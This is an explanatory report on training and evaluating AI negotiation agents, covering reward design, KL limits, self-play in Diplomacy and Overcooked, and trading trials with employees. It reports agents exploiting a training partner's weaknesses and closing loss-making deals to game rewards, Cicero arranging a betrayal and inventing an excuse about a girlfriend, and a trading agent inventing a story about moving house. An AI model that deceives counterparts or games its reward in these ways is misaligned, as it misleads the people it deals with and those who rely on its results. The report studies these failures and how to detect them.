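The small seller with the stray brackets had a KL of 0.313 and failed three of the four checks. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the triple rate had a KL of 0.437, the highest in the study at that stage of training, and passed all four. A KL alarm set at 0.3 would have stopped both sellers, and one set at 0.4 would have stopped only the seller that passed.

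KL measures how much a model's probabilities have changed, regardless of whether the change is good. Suppose a seller doubles its use of some opening, from 20 to 40 percent of its messages. If nothing else changes, the divergence is

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}\approx 0.10$$

The result is the same for an empty stock phrase and for a useful question about what the buyer needs.

KL may still be useful for comparing versions of one model. For the smallest seller, it was about 0.009 at the shared rate, 0.047 at three times that rate and 0.313 at ten times that rate, and only the last version failed. Three runs are too few to set a threshold, and the comparison with the 31-billion seller suggests that a threshold for one size wouldn't suit another.

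The larger seller also had faults, which the researchers found with checks they added later. In the used-car negotiations, a detector flagged 78.1 percent of its openings as written in the buyer's voice, compared with 14.1 percent for the version trained at the shared rate. The detector was unreliable. It also flagged 87.5 percent of openings from the smallest untrained seller and 57.8 percent from Claude Sonnet 5, so 78.1 percent is probably not the true rate. The gap between this seller and the other 31-billion-parameter sellers, which ranged from 14 to 27 percent, is better evidence that something had changed.

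This seller also began 30.3 percent of its turns with the same three words, about twice as often as the version trained at the shared rate. But all its negotiations ended in a deal, and it scored almost equally well against both buyers. Its contracts were worth 1.239 to the two sides combined, compared with 1.202 for the other version. Its style had become narrow and sometimes confused, but it showed no sign of exploiting one buyer. On used cars, it gained almost nothing over the untrained model, though with only 128 negotiations, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

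### What a failed deal costs

Whether stubbornness pays depends on how often the partner gives in and on what the agent loses if it doesn't. Suppose an agent can take a deal worth $u$ now or hold out for one worth $v$, and a failed negotiation costs it $d$. If the partner gives in with probability $q$, holding out is better when

$$q>\frac{u+d}{v+d}$$

With Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty of 0.3 for failing to reach a deal, an agent that could take 0.5 should hold out for 0.8 if its partner yields more than about 73 percent of the time. An agent trained against a partner that yields in 80 percent of games will therefore learn to hold out. Against a buyer that yields only half the time, holding out earns 0.25 on average, half of what the agent could have had by settling.

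The reward in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes failure cheaper. If the buyer has a budget $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on price $P$, the buyer earns

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

In one game, a bottle of cologne was listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The trained buyer got it for $30, for a reward of (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon raised its offer to its full budget, which earned zero. Walking away also earns zero. An offer above the budget or a malformed reply ends the game with a reward of −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, any deal also earns −1, so the buyer's best choice is to walk away.

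The buyer practised on 802 Amazon products, with 512 negotiations in each round of training. Its behaviour went through four phases:

1. In rounds 0 to 12, it stopped opening close to its budget and made much lower offers, which brought better deals.
2. In rounds 12 to 20, its offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. Conversations grew longer and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point.
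3. In rounds 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and agreements recovered.
4. In rounds 30 to 60, it lowered its openings again, but this time it still closed about 90 percent of the deals that could benefit both sides.

During the deadlock, the average reward stayed roughly level because a few excellent deals made up for many failures. For example, scoring 0.8 half the time and zero otherwise gives the same average as scoring 0.4 every time. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen progress pause and missed a large change in behaviour.

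The paper attributes the fourth phase to better persuasion, noting that the conversations grew longer and the deals still closed. The buyer may instead have learned how this particular seller concedes. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the buyer's offers the same and replacing its arguments with plain statements of the price, but they report no such test.

The training program intercepted any seller reply that went below the seller's cost or broke the format, so the buyer couldn't profit from an impossible concession. But the seller could still give up almost all its profit. On 128 new products, the trained buyer closed 92 percent of its deals with this seller and captured 84 percent of the bargaining range. The training used no KL penalty, yet the buyer's quoted messages are ordinary English.

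The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when it faced GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. GPT-5.4 playing the buyer earned 0.18 against the same seller, so a good part of the trained buyer's skill carried over. But the trained buyer's agreement rate dropped from 92 to 75 percent, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed about 91 percent of its deals with either seller. The paper gives 0.408 both as the average reward and as the average share of the range in completed deals. These can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If 0.408 is the share, the reward was about 0.31, still higher than GPT-5.4's 0.18.

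The researchers also told the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge. The trained buyer earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 against these versions, more than any other buyer tested. Since all three were the seller it had trained against with new instructions, these results are weaker evidence than the GPT-5.4 result of how the buyer would do against an unfamiliar seller.

Bergemann and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their reward scored an agent's share of the range as zero both when it walked away and when it accepted a price that lost money, so closing a deal could raise the reward but could hardly lower it. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter seller reached agreement with GPT-4.1 in 97.3 percent of negotiations. Imitation made it more selective and cut the rate to 49.3 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99.0 percent. Its share of the range barely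 changed, from 39.4 percent before training to 40.2 percent at the end.

Leaving out failed deals makes the imitation stage look better than it was. In completed deals, it raised the sellers' share of the gains to between 51 and 68 percent, depending on the model, the opponent and the price of the item. Even at the top of that range, a seller that closes 49.3 percent of its deals captures only about 34 percent of the available gains (0.493 × 0.68). The untrained model closed 97.3 percent of its deals with a 39.4 percent share, capturing about 38 percent (0.973 × 0.394).

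The pressure to close deals also led the 8-billion-parameter seller to make bad ones. When no price could have suited both sides, it still made a deal with o3-mini in 4.0 percent of cases before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalizing deals that lose money, which would make walking away the better choice.

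A partner that is ready to leave can also discourage stubbornness. In Deal or No Deal, the untrained model used by Hua and colleagues sometimes repeated nearly the same proposal until the other side walked out. Training by imitation made this repetition more common, but a version trained for reward failed to reach a deal in 0.5 percent of games, compared with 4.5 percent for the version trained only by imitation. In the 2018 experiments on the same game, training for reward made such failures more common.

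### Telling hard bargaining from a degenerate tactic

A demanding tactic is useful if it is still profitable against partners the agent hasn't practised with, after counting failed negotiations. Tests therefore need to vary the partner first and report the results for each one separately. If GPT-5.6-Terra had been the only test buyer, the small seller with the stray brackets would have looked like a clear success, even though the researchers had kept that buyer out of training. An untrained model can profit from one opponent's weakness in the same way. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell in 11.5 percent of the cases where no price could have suited both sides, but it never got a copy of itself to do so.

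An evaluation has to report both the deal rate and the value of the deals, because each can improve while the other gets worse. When Hua and colleagues trained their model to schedule meetings for a client, it arranged meetings in 74 percent of games, compared with 92 percent for a model trained on a different task. But it got the client's best available slot in 38 percent of games, compared with 16 percent for the other model, and 35 percent of its games were worth nothing to the client, compared with 63 percent.

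The partner's result is also useful, but a loss for the partner doesn't prove that the tactic is degenerate. At the shared learning rate, about nine tenths of what Tabacof and Joglekar's two largest sellers gained came from the buyer's losses. Those sellers still reached a deal almost every time, so they were just driving a harder bargain. At the triple rate, only about half of the gain came from the buyer's losses, and the two sides' combined value rose.

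A program can easily count how often an agent starts a message with the same few words, and how often it makes the same demand several turns in a row. The right comparison is with the untrained version of the same model. A single limit for all models would be misleading, because two of the 12-billion-parameter sellers began almost 40 percent of their turns with one three-word phrase, more than the 31-billion-parameter seller that raised concern.

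Someone also has to read the transcripts, because an invented market price could pass every numerical check if it persuades buyers from any model family and helps close the deal. A reader can catch it by comparing the claim with the information the agent had. Reading exactly what each side received can also reveal faults in the test. An early version of Tabacof and Joglekar's test program removed the seller's sentences before the buyer saw them and allowed only half the intended number of turns. Correcting these and other errors changed some scores by as much as 0.4, far more than any difference between the trained sellers.

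Tabacof and Joglekar could also have tested a scripted seller that names one fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept, which would have taken little effort. If the script scored nearly as well as a trained model, the buyers would be giving in too easily, and a high score against them would be poor evidence of negotiating skill.

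## Does staying close to human play make an agent better at dealing with people?

In games where players need one another's cooperation, agents that plan around a realistic model of human play have done better with people than agents trained by self-play alone. Most of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. In the clearest experiment, the players couldn't talk, so the human data improved the agents' choice of moves rather than their English.

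### When self-play is enough

In two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee behind self-play rests on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose self-play has found an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ and the agent then meets a stranger who plays some other strategy $\pi_2$. The stranger can't do better with $\pi_2$ than with $\pi_2^*$, and the agent gains whatever the stranger loses, so

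$$u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\ \ge\ u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$$

where $u_1$ is the agent's expected payoff. In a balanced game the right-hand side is zero, which means that the agent doesn't lose on average to anyone. It needs no information about how people play, and their mistakes can only help it.

This argument fails when the players can win or lose together, because a partner's unexpected move may hurt both. Suppose an opener and a responder have 10 points to share, and each demands some number of points without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

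Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. If the responder always asks for 2, the opener should ask for 8, since asking for 7 leaves a point unclaimed and asking for 9 gets the opener nothing. A self-play pair can settle on this split as easily as on an equal one. Suppose the norm among people is 5 each.

| Opener | Responder | Total demanded | Opener's score | Responder's score |
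|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent asks for 8 | Its training partner asks for 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Self-play agent asks for 8 | Person asks for 5 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent anchored to the human norm asks for 5 | Person asks for 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent anchored to the human norm asks for 5 | Self-play agent asks for 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

More self-play wouldn't help the first agent, because asking for 8 is already the best reply to its partner. Anchoring can also lose points, as in the bottom row, where the anchored agent gets 3 fewer than it could have from a partner willing to accept 2.

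### Diplomacy without words

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the units of one European power and try to capture a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their written orders simultaneously. These orders need not match what they promised. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

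*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that Diplomacy is designed so that no player can win without help. Researchers often use no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players can communicate only through their moves. They usually score an unfinished game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or about 14.3 percent.

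In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. They first tested it on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78 percent.

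The guarantee of safety against every opponent applies only at an exact equilibrium, and an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5 percent of its games. But the people who played DORA didn't find the weaknesses that this opponent exploited.

The researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another in the seven-player game. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games and planned one turn ahead. A third agent started from networks trained on human games and continued training by self-play.

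| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did worse than average among copies of the other. If DORA were simply a weak player, SearchBot should have done well among six copies of it. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points were incompatible with each other.

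Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on different conventions. When two powers attack a third, they have to agree which unit moves and which supports it, because a support order has no effect unless it matches the move exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it, but a player who expects the other one wastes the turn.

The agent that started from human games did best when the researchers froze its move-proposal network during self-play and stopped training early. But its 36.3 percent came from games with human-like software, not people.

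### Planning around a model of human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built human habits into the planning itself. Their method, piKL, treats each player $i$ as someone who wants a good result but also tends to do what people usually do:

$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives the probabilities of the player's possible actions, $\pi_{-i}$ gives everyone else's, and $u_i$ is the expected score. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ comes from a model trained to imitate human games, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. The formula has the same form as the KL penalty used to train language models, but it applies to moves instead of words, and the agent can use it while it plans each turn.

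In Diplomacy, the planner works roughly as follows:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
2. The planner estimates $Q(a)$, the average value of each action $a$, given its current predictions for the other players.
3. It gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.
4. It averages these probabilities with its earlier predictions and repeats the process.

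In the demand game, a strong enough anchor can break the 8–2 convention. Suppose people in both roles ask for 5 nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, openers ask for 8 and responders ask for 2. If an opener always asks for 8, a responder gets 2 points by asking for 2 and nothing by asking for 5. With $\lambda=1$, the responder's odds of asking for 2 are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{(2-0)/1}\approx 0.82$$

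so it asks for 2 about 45 percent of the time. Asking for 8 now earns the opener only 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points on average, while asking for 5 always earns 5. The opener's odds of asking for 8 therefore fall to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{(3.6-5)/1}\approx 0.03$$

and the pair returns to the human norm. With $\lambda=0.1$, the responder's odds of giving in are more than 50 million to one and the 8–2 split survives. But a pair that starts at the human norm will stay there even with the weaker anchor, because an opener who switches to 8 will usually get nothing.

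Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 no-press Diplomacy games held out of training, and had each version play 700 games against copies of the imitation model. With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored slightly higher than a planner with no anchor and predicted human orders better. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1 percent of the time.

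Planning can also make predictions of human moves more accurate. In chess, a model that imitated players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2 percent of such players' moves on its own and 54.3 percent when combined with search. This is presumably because strong players look ahead, and a model that only imitates their moves captures that imperfectly.

### Diplodocus against people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used an extended version of piKL to train an agent called Diplodocus by self-play and to plan its moves in real games. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout training.

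When Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves, it draws their values of $\lambda$ at random from a range, usually 0.0001 to 0.1, to allow for different styles of play. For its own orders it uses 0.0001 on every turn but the first. It therefore predicts that others will play much like people, but is almost free to choose the best reply itself. Similarly, an opener in the demand game with accurate predictions would ask for 5 because that is its best choice, even if nothing tied its own demand to human habits.

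The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it controlled. BRBot, one of the two other agents, had trained to find the best reply to a fixed model that imitated people.

| Agent | Average score in 50 games | Standard error | Rank among 43 players |
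|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger anchor in training) | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker anchor in training) | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the powers they played. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be due to chance. They also found that the contractor running the tournament had ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

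DORA's 13 percent is close to the 14.3 percent that an average player would earn. Self-play without human data had produced an agent that beat experts in the two-player game but played about average in games with people. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

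Further tests against a mixed group of software agents help show when the anchor matters. DORA scored 13 percent. A similar agent that started from human games but then trained freely scored 15 percent, and one whose move proposals stayed fixed during self-play scored 20 percent. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. All these agents had the same network design, so network size doesn't explain the differences, but their planning methods also varied.

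Starting from human data helped little unless something kept the agent near human play afterwards. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on more than 150,000 human games and then continued training it by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the self-play made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

BRBot's respectable result suggests that training against a fixed model that imitates human play can work fairly well. But an agent that trains only against such a model can learn to exploit blunders that people rarely make. The researchers credit Diplodocus's advantage partly to its more realistic training opponents, which avoid the worst of those blunders because they also plan ahead.

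### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Diplodocus played Diplomacy without messages. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the full game, with private messages in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Cicero uses piKL to plan its moves and a separate language model to write messages about them.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It learned from text on the internet and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games of Diplomacy. What it writes depends on an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. Each message comes about in four steps:

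1. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses Cicero's own orders. From the orders that the recipient might plausibly give, it picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes a message to fit those orders. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, for instance, the message might ask for support there.
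4. Filters check the message, and Cicero sends it only if it passes.

Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the latest version.

To train the language model in this way, the researchers had to attach an intent to every human message. They trained a second model on conversations that seemed truthful and had it predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended at that message. They used these predictions rather than the orders players eventually gave, because people lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the predicted intents matched the content of the messages 97 percent of the time.

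Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They found 93 percent of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 percent for a version that received the board state but no intent. They rated 37 percent of Cicero's messages as notably high in quality, compared with 29 percent for the other version.

The filters deal with several kinds of bad message:

- **Nonsense.** Sixteen classifiers look for mistakes typical of language models. In a test on 362 messages, they caught 83 percent of the nonsensical ones.
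- **Contradictions of the plan.** Another filter removes messages that make the intended orders less likely. It caught 65 percent of the contradictions in a test on 1,013 messages, and removed 24 percent of all messages.
- **Damaging disclosures.** A message that tells an enemy where Cicero will attack may be accurate but foolish. Cicero estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that lower its expected score.

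Further filters remove toxic, repetitive and off-topic messages.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where turns lasted five minutes and the other players weren't told they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. It finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they had recognised it as a machine.

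This is strong evidence that the whole system could work with people. It doesn't show how much the conversation contributed, because the researchers didn't enter a silent Cicero, or one with a different planner, in the league.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the conversation. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, in which people knew they would meet it. However, it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled.

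To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the negotiations and compared them with the final ones. People adopted 10.9 percent of Cicero's suggestions that differed from their original plans, and 21.1 percent of such suggestions from other people. By this measure, Cicero was about half as persuasive as a human player.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Mike Lewis, who worked on Cicero and had led the 2017 negotiation study, went further and wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of the games and called Cicero "an expert liar".

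Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, then told England that it would help defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise.

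In another game, a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains how such things could happen. Cicero writes each message to fit the orders it plans for the current turn, so a statement about those orders should be true when it is written. But the plan may change with the next message, making an earlier promise false. For later turns, the intended orders come from a model that imitates people, so a long-term promise doesn't reflect a plan that Cicero has worked out. The orders also don't determine what it should write about a girlfriend, so the language model produced the sort of excuse a person might give.

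The two sides also mean different things by honesty. The developers tried to make Cicero's messages match the orders it planned. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The North Sea episode is hard to reconcile with "never intentionally backstab", but a few selected transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people.

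Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated how often players broke their word by using software to compare the moves they promised with the moves they made. It found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real and the software couldn't detect false promises of a general alliance. They still suggest that Cicero broke specific promises no more often than people did, which supports calling it "largely honest" by the standards of a game in which betrayal is common.

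Players, however, marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They also admitted to lying in about 5 percent of their own messages to Cicero and about 2 percent of those to one another. Such distrust hurts an agent that depends on alliances, whatever the cause. It may reflect a distrust of machines as well as anything Cicero wrote, because the players knew that a machine was present and had usually identified it by the end.

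### Varied partners in place of human data

Researchers have found the same weakness in self-play in fully cooperative games, along with a possible substitute for human data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for 20 points. They can easily block each other or both go for the same plate.

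The researchers collected about 16 games between people for each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. One agent then trained with this model as its partner, while others trained only with software that was also learning the game. The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves. They struggled to match an agent that only imitated people when the partner was a second human model, built from different games. The agent that had trained with the first human model did much better with this new partner.

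With real people, the agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents in most of the kitchens, though by a smaller margin. Like Diplodocus, it trained to respond well to people rather than to copy them. The human model has to be reasonably good, however. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning agent an inaccurate one, it sometimes got stuck and did worse than a planner with no human model.

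Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a varied group of training partners instead of a model of human play. They trained self-play agents separately and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then learned to cooperate with the whole group. Since its partners had different habits and levels of skill, it couldn't rely on one private convention. In Overcooked, it scored higher with people than both agents trained by ordinary self-play and an agent trained with a model of human play.

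*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar success with partners chosen to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to score above the average for people paired with an expert human.

Varied training partners help only if their variety includes the things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignored this preference and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had varied only in how they made onion soup, because they all pursued the most profitable recipe.

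In bargaining, a collection of agents that all maximise their own points could have the same gap, since it might not include any agent that turns down a profitable offer because it seems unfair. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues observed that methods without human data had worked in simplified settings but hadn't yet proved competitive with people in large games.

### Anchored wording and anchored strategy

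Anchoring an agent's wording keeps its sentences close to what people write, while anchoring its strategy affects which offers and moves it makes or expects from others. An agent that opens the demand game with "I'd like eight, please" is using perfect English but will still get nothing from a person who asks for five.

The Diplomacy results support anchoring an agent's strategy to human play. Language drift can't explain DORA's poor fit with human-like players, because DORA didn't use language, and Diplodocus improved on it using only data on human moves. Cicero's strategy and language were both anchored to human data, so its league results can't show how much each anchor helped.

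Wongkamjan and colleagues varied the messages in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate and the other four could not. Some of the communicating copies used ordinary English, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old human games. The best kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero already predict one another fairly well without talking, and a person would probably react worse than Cicero to an ally who sent random messages.

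More recent language-model research has used software opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for Diplomacy without messages and tested it against earlier agents, including Cicero. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose models played the full game as France against six copies of a smaller language model. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2 on the benchmark when nobody could send messages. With negotiation the gap was 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Negotiation may have narrowed o3's lead, but six copies of one model are a poor substitute for six people with their own conventions.

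For a bargaining agent, anchoring strategy would mean predicting which offers people accept and when they walk away. A piKL-style model wouldn't get this right automatically. Someone facing a demand for 8 points earns more by accepting 2 than by refusing, so the part of the model that maximises points predicts that they will accept. Many of the people who played Facebook's bots refused and got zero. The model can predict such refusals only through its anchor, and only if the human games the anchor was trained on include enough stubborn opponents to show how people respond to them.

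## How much of this carries over to real negotiations?

Self-play can teach an agent to respect a budget and compare offers, but its rewards rely on information that real negotiators often lack. In two recent experiments, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of real people. They haggled competently but made some poor trades, mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

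### One supplier contract

Games such as Deal or No Deal list everything the players can bargain over and give each item an exact value. The players get a score as soon as they agree, and they never have to deal with each other again. A supplier contract may have none of these features, but companies already use software to negotiate such contracts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using a platform from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators couldn't have handled one by one.

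In a hypothetical case, a retailer buys 100,000 boxes a year at $2.00 each, and its agent trains on a reward equal to the money it saves. Each cent off the price saves $1,000, so an 8-cent discount earns a reward of $8,000.

Suppose the supplier grants the discount on condition that it can deliver weekly instead of daily. Delivery isn't on the list of terms, so agreeing to this doesn't lower the agent's reward. But the retailer has to rent storage for $12,000, which leaves it $4,000 worse off even with the discount. An agent trained on this reward will learn to concede anything that isn't on the list.

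A longer list helps only if someone can put a price on each term. If the retailer borrows at 6 percent, paying its bills 30 days later saves it

$$200{,}000\times 0.06\times\frac{30}{365}\approx \$1{,}000$$

a year. But suppose a manager who remembers a bad month for cash tells the agent that the delay is worth $5,000. The agent could then accept a price rise of 4 cents in exchange and collect a reward of $1,000, for a deal that costs the retailer $3,000.

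The score may also come too early. A supplier that has cut its price too far might fail halfway through the year. The retailer would have saved $4,000 on the first 50,000 boxes, but would pay $10,000 extra for the rest if a competitor charged $2.20. A program that scores contracts on signing would already have credited the agent with the full $8,000. Waiting a year would make the score more accurate, but reward training needs thousands of scores.

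Hard bargaining can also put next year's contract at risk. If it raises the retailer's chance of losing the supplier from 10 to 40 percent, and finding a new supplier costs $30,000, the expected loss rises by $9,000, which is more than the discount. Negotiation researchers measure part of this effect with ratings of "subjective value". According to *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, an article from MIT's Sloan business school, the term covers how negotiators feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. A developer can ask people for such ratings, though not after every practice game.

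Some real deals are much closer to the games. A retailer buying a standard item from a supplier it may never use again loses little by judging the deal on price alone.

### Agents that traded for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bought and sold real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each got $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in English on the office messaging system. They couldn't consult the people they represented.

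Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and participants actually exchanged goods based on the deals from one of these. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants rated the results before they learned which run was real.

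In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants' fairness ratings averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, so other people may be less enthusiastic.

People with the stronger model did better. In the mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. To compare prices, Anthropic looked at 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

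Participants didn't notice the difference, and gave deals by the two models almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. This is a problem for using customer satisfaction as a reward where no automatic score exists, because satisfied customers may be losing money.

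The agents also had little information to work with. One bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well agents could judge the reading tastes of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books. The agent put a pair of those books in the same order as the person did 61 percent of the time.

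Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. The agent's ranking would still make a poor training reward. If an agent swapped one book for another whenever its ranking favoured the swap, and the pairs came up at random, 39 percent of the swaps would leave the person with a book they liked less. Training would reinforce those swaps along with the good ones. The damage might be smaller in practice, since the agent's mistakes probably involve books the person likes about equally.

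Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. It then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. *Project Deal* had suggested the same. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the difference wasn't statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for that.

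There is no evidence that the agents in either experiment had trained by bargaining with copies of themselves, so the results don't show whether self-play works. They do show that a developer would have to supplement self-play with information about the client, because an agent can't learn from more haggling practice which snowboard its client already has.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

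Instructions mattered more in a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiation agents. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from the instructions. These were far more elaborate than the requests in Anthropic's interviews, and the competition included about 120,000 negotiations, enough to reveal small effects.

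Every agent negotiated with every other agent in three settings. In one, a buyer and a seller negotiated only the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant, and a recruiter with a job candidate. These two covered several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The agents could walk away from any negotiation.

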